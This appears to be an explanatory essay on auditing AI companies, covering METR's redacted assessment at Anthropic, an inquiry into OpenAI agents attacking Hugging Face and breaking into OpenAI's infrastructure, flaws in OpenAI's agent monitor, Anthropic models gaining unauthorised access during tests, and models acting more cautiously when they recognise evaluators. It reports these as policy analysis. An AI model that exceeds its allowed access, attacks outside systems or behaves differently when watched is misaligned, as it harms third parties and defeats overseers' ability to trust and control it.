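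Readers lack much of the evidence they would need to choose between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but withholding the information also suits the company commercially, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

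METR handled the redactions openly. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. An accountant auditing financial controls would have to disclaim an opinion or withdraw after such a restriction. No such rule binds METR, so it could disclose the change and continue. Readers at least know not to treat the assessment as evidence of how much computing Anthropic devotes to safety.

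The same access let METR check the part of the August risk report about AI automating Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the report also differed on how much AI had sped up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described a significant speed-up that had not yet doubled the pace of research, while the private version gave a central estimate of a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report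 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement could be literally true. But it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. An auditor who checked only whether the statement was accurate would have missed the problem.

### An inquiry after an incident at OpenAI

METR's August investigation at OpenAI covered a single incident, the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had questions to answer but no list of requirements to measure the company against.

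Several things remained beyond their reach in the six days they spent there:

- **Other periods.** METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. That mostly left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- **The model's behaviour.** The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations by repeating the agents' situation with one detail changed.
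- **The truth of some records.** According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. They therefore couldn't treat a transcript as a reliable account of events just because OpenAI's systems had stored it.
- **OpenAI's safeguards.** These were outside the agreed questions, so the report can't reassure anyone that a similar attack would fail.

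METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI on a separate review of one of those safeguards, the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A retest would be the obvious next step, because the public has only the company's word that the patches work.

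### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful contrast because it requires a precise calculation. It covers employers and employment agencies that use software to score or sort candidates. The auditor computes an "impact ratio", which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 700 applicants for interviews:

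| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.73 |

The women's ratio is 22% divided by 30%, or 0.73. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women.

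Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, a consistency most AI audits can't offer. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.73 above and keep using the tool without breaking that law, even though US federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

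The ratio can also look good when the tool treats people badly. A tool that selects candidates at random would score close to 1 for every large group, but it would be useless for finding good employees. In some circumstances, an employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which can hide problems at individual employers. If the tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women at one employer, and the reverse at another of the same size, the pooled ratio is 1.

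A bigger problem is that few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and found that 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software, because the city's rules apply only when a tool's output largely determines the decision, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer that concludes its recruiters give the score less weight doesn't have to publish an audit or explain why it hasn't. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell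 whether such an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

The city could find out by asking employers for their records, but it has done little of this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about the subject to the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place.

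The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, since the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Even so, the difference suggests that the department's low count was due more to its method of checking than to employers' compliance.

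Relying on complaints was never likely to work well, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and those who find no audit on a website cannot tell whether one was required. If employers had to publish a short statement explaining why they considered a tool exempt, applicants and the city would have something to check.

### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. These audits cover far more than AI, but they include the software that recommends posts and videos, and the platform's assessment of the risks this software creates for society. The first reports came out in late 2024.

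The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means roughly that the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements. Under the European Commission's audit rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

That rule stops a platform from hiding a serious failure behind many minor successes, but it makes the overall opinions hard to compare. A platform that fails one obligation out of 40 gets the same negative opinion as one that fails 20. The share of platforms with a negative opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well they comply, and a reader has to read the conclusions one by one.

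Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two assurance levels, even though much of the law is open to interpretation. For example, platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, and their measures against serious risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these terms. The platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and the auditor has to decide whether those benchmarks are good enough.

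Suppose a platform aims to handle each report of illegal content within seven days and nearly always does. If the auditor accepts that benchmark, the positive conclusion depends partly on the platform's own reading of the law. If the auditor decides that "timely" in the law means two days, the platform can object that a private firm is inventing legal requirements. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same records without either making a mistake. Only regulators and courts can settle what the law means. Until they do, auditors should state which benchmark they used and what they would have concluded under a stricter one.

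The European system has stronger requirements for following up on an audit. A platform that doesn't get a positive opinion has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to report how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it has done instead. It must then publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information. Local Law 144 requires nothing comparable of a New York employer with an impact ratio of 0.73.

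### Evaluators inside the laboratories

By late 2026, frontier developers were bringing evaluators into their offices. Anthropic hosts six METR staff. It has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The White House accord's year-end deadline for hiring an auditor will probably increase demand.

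METR, a donor-funded nonprofit, took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment or from OpenAI for its investigation, so it had no fee to lose. In New York and under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the organisation being audited normally pays. Some dependence remains, however. Anthropic gave METR free AI use for its data analysis and provides the embedded team's equipment and workspace. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

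The work also takes a lot of scarce labour. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 27 person-weeks, for one question at one company. Repeating it every quarter at all six signatories of the White House accord would take about 14 full-time specialists, not counting any work on security, biological risks or whether staff follow the company's policies.

An evaluator that works with several developers can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The drawback was that each company had a say in what METR could disclose about it.

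An audit team's range of skills, as well as its size, limits what it can cover. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. He also told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none. METR's experience suggests that he overstates this, because its researchers used AI to work through more than a thousand long transcripts. But they also needed interviews to learn how OpenAI had compiled the transcripts.

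Auditors who work alongside staff can have such conversations more easily, but they find it harder to stay impartial. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but each new team would have to get to know the company.

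Embedding could affect the models' behaviour. In August, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company. An evaluator who works through a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so evaluators can't rely on the reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised them.

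Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when the model has no cues that anyone is checking. Steinhardt replies that random samples of past use don't help anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both samples and tests.

### Better conduct or false comfort

Audits can improve a company's conduct before the auditor finds anything, because a company that has to hand over its records must first collect them and may notice something it had overlooked. For example, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and had disclosed three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

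Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and that the company found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also notified everyone affected. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might have missed it without METR's request. Nineteen days after publishing the results of the wider search, Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

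The second part of the argument is that an outsider can contradict the company. In its reviews of the August risk report, METR gave the public a less favourable account of Anthropic's monitoring than the company had, and a less reassuring one of how close Anthropic was to an early-warning threshold. A company that expects to be contradicted has a reason to write more candidly next time. METR's monitoring exercise at OpenAI also supports the argument, because it identified weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since fixed.

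All of these examples come from companies that chose to let evaluators in, so they don't show what audits would do at a company that wanted to hide something. They also have no comparison group, so nobody knows what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without METR. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat had a comparison group, and pollution fell, but only under rules that stopped the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

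Critics can accept that auditors find some problems and still worry that the word "audited" reassures people far more than the work justifies, and that governments and customers then ask for less. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes this case about METR, the best-known evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges replies that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no power over Anthropic that the company can't take away.

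SE Gyges questions METR's independence by quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access and did drop the check on computing, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But SE Gyges is mainly arguing against treating METR as a substitute for a regulator. That argument doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and several of them were unwelcome to Anthropic.

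Local Law 144 supports the false-comfort argument more strongly than anything METR has done. New Yorkers could reasonably believe that the city makes employers check their hiring software for bias, but almost none of the employers in Wright and colleagues' sample had published an audit, and the city was barely checking for compliance. The Digital Services Act gives the argument more limited support because, although a positive conclusion may rest on a benchmark that the platform chose, readers can at least see the conclusions and the platform's response to criticism.

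Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI, is wary of the word "audit" for a different reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor who confirms a vague claim adds little except an air of authority. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one.

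Cotra thinks that the OpenAI investigation came close to this standard and that a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she could. Six weeks after she wrote that, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration without most of its most informative evidence. Readers had to take more on trust in this assessment than in the OpenAI one, even though METR had seen more inside Anthropic.
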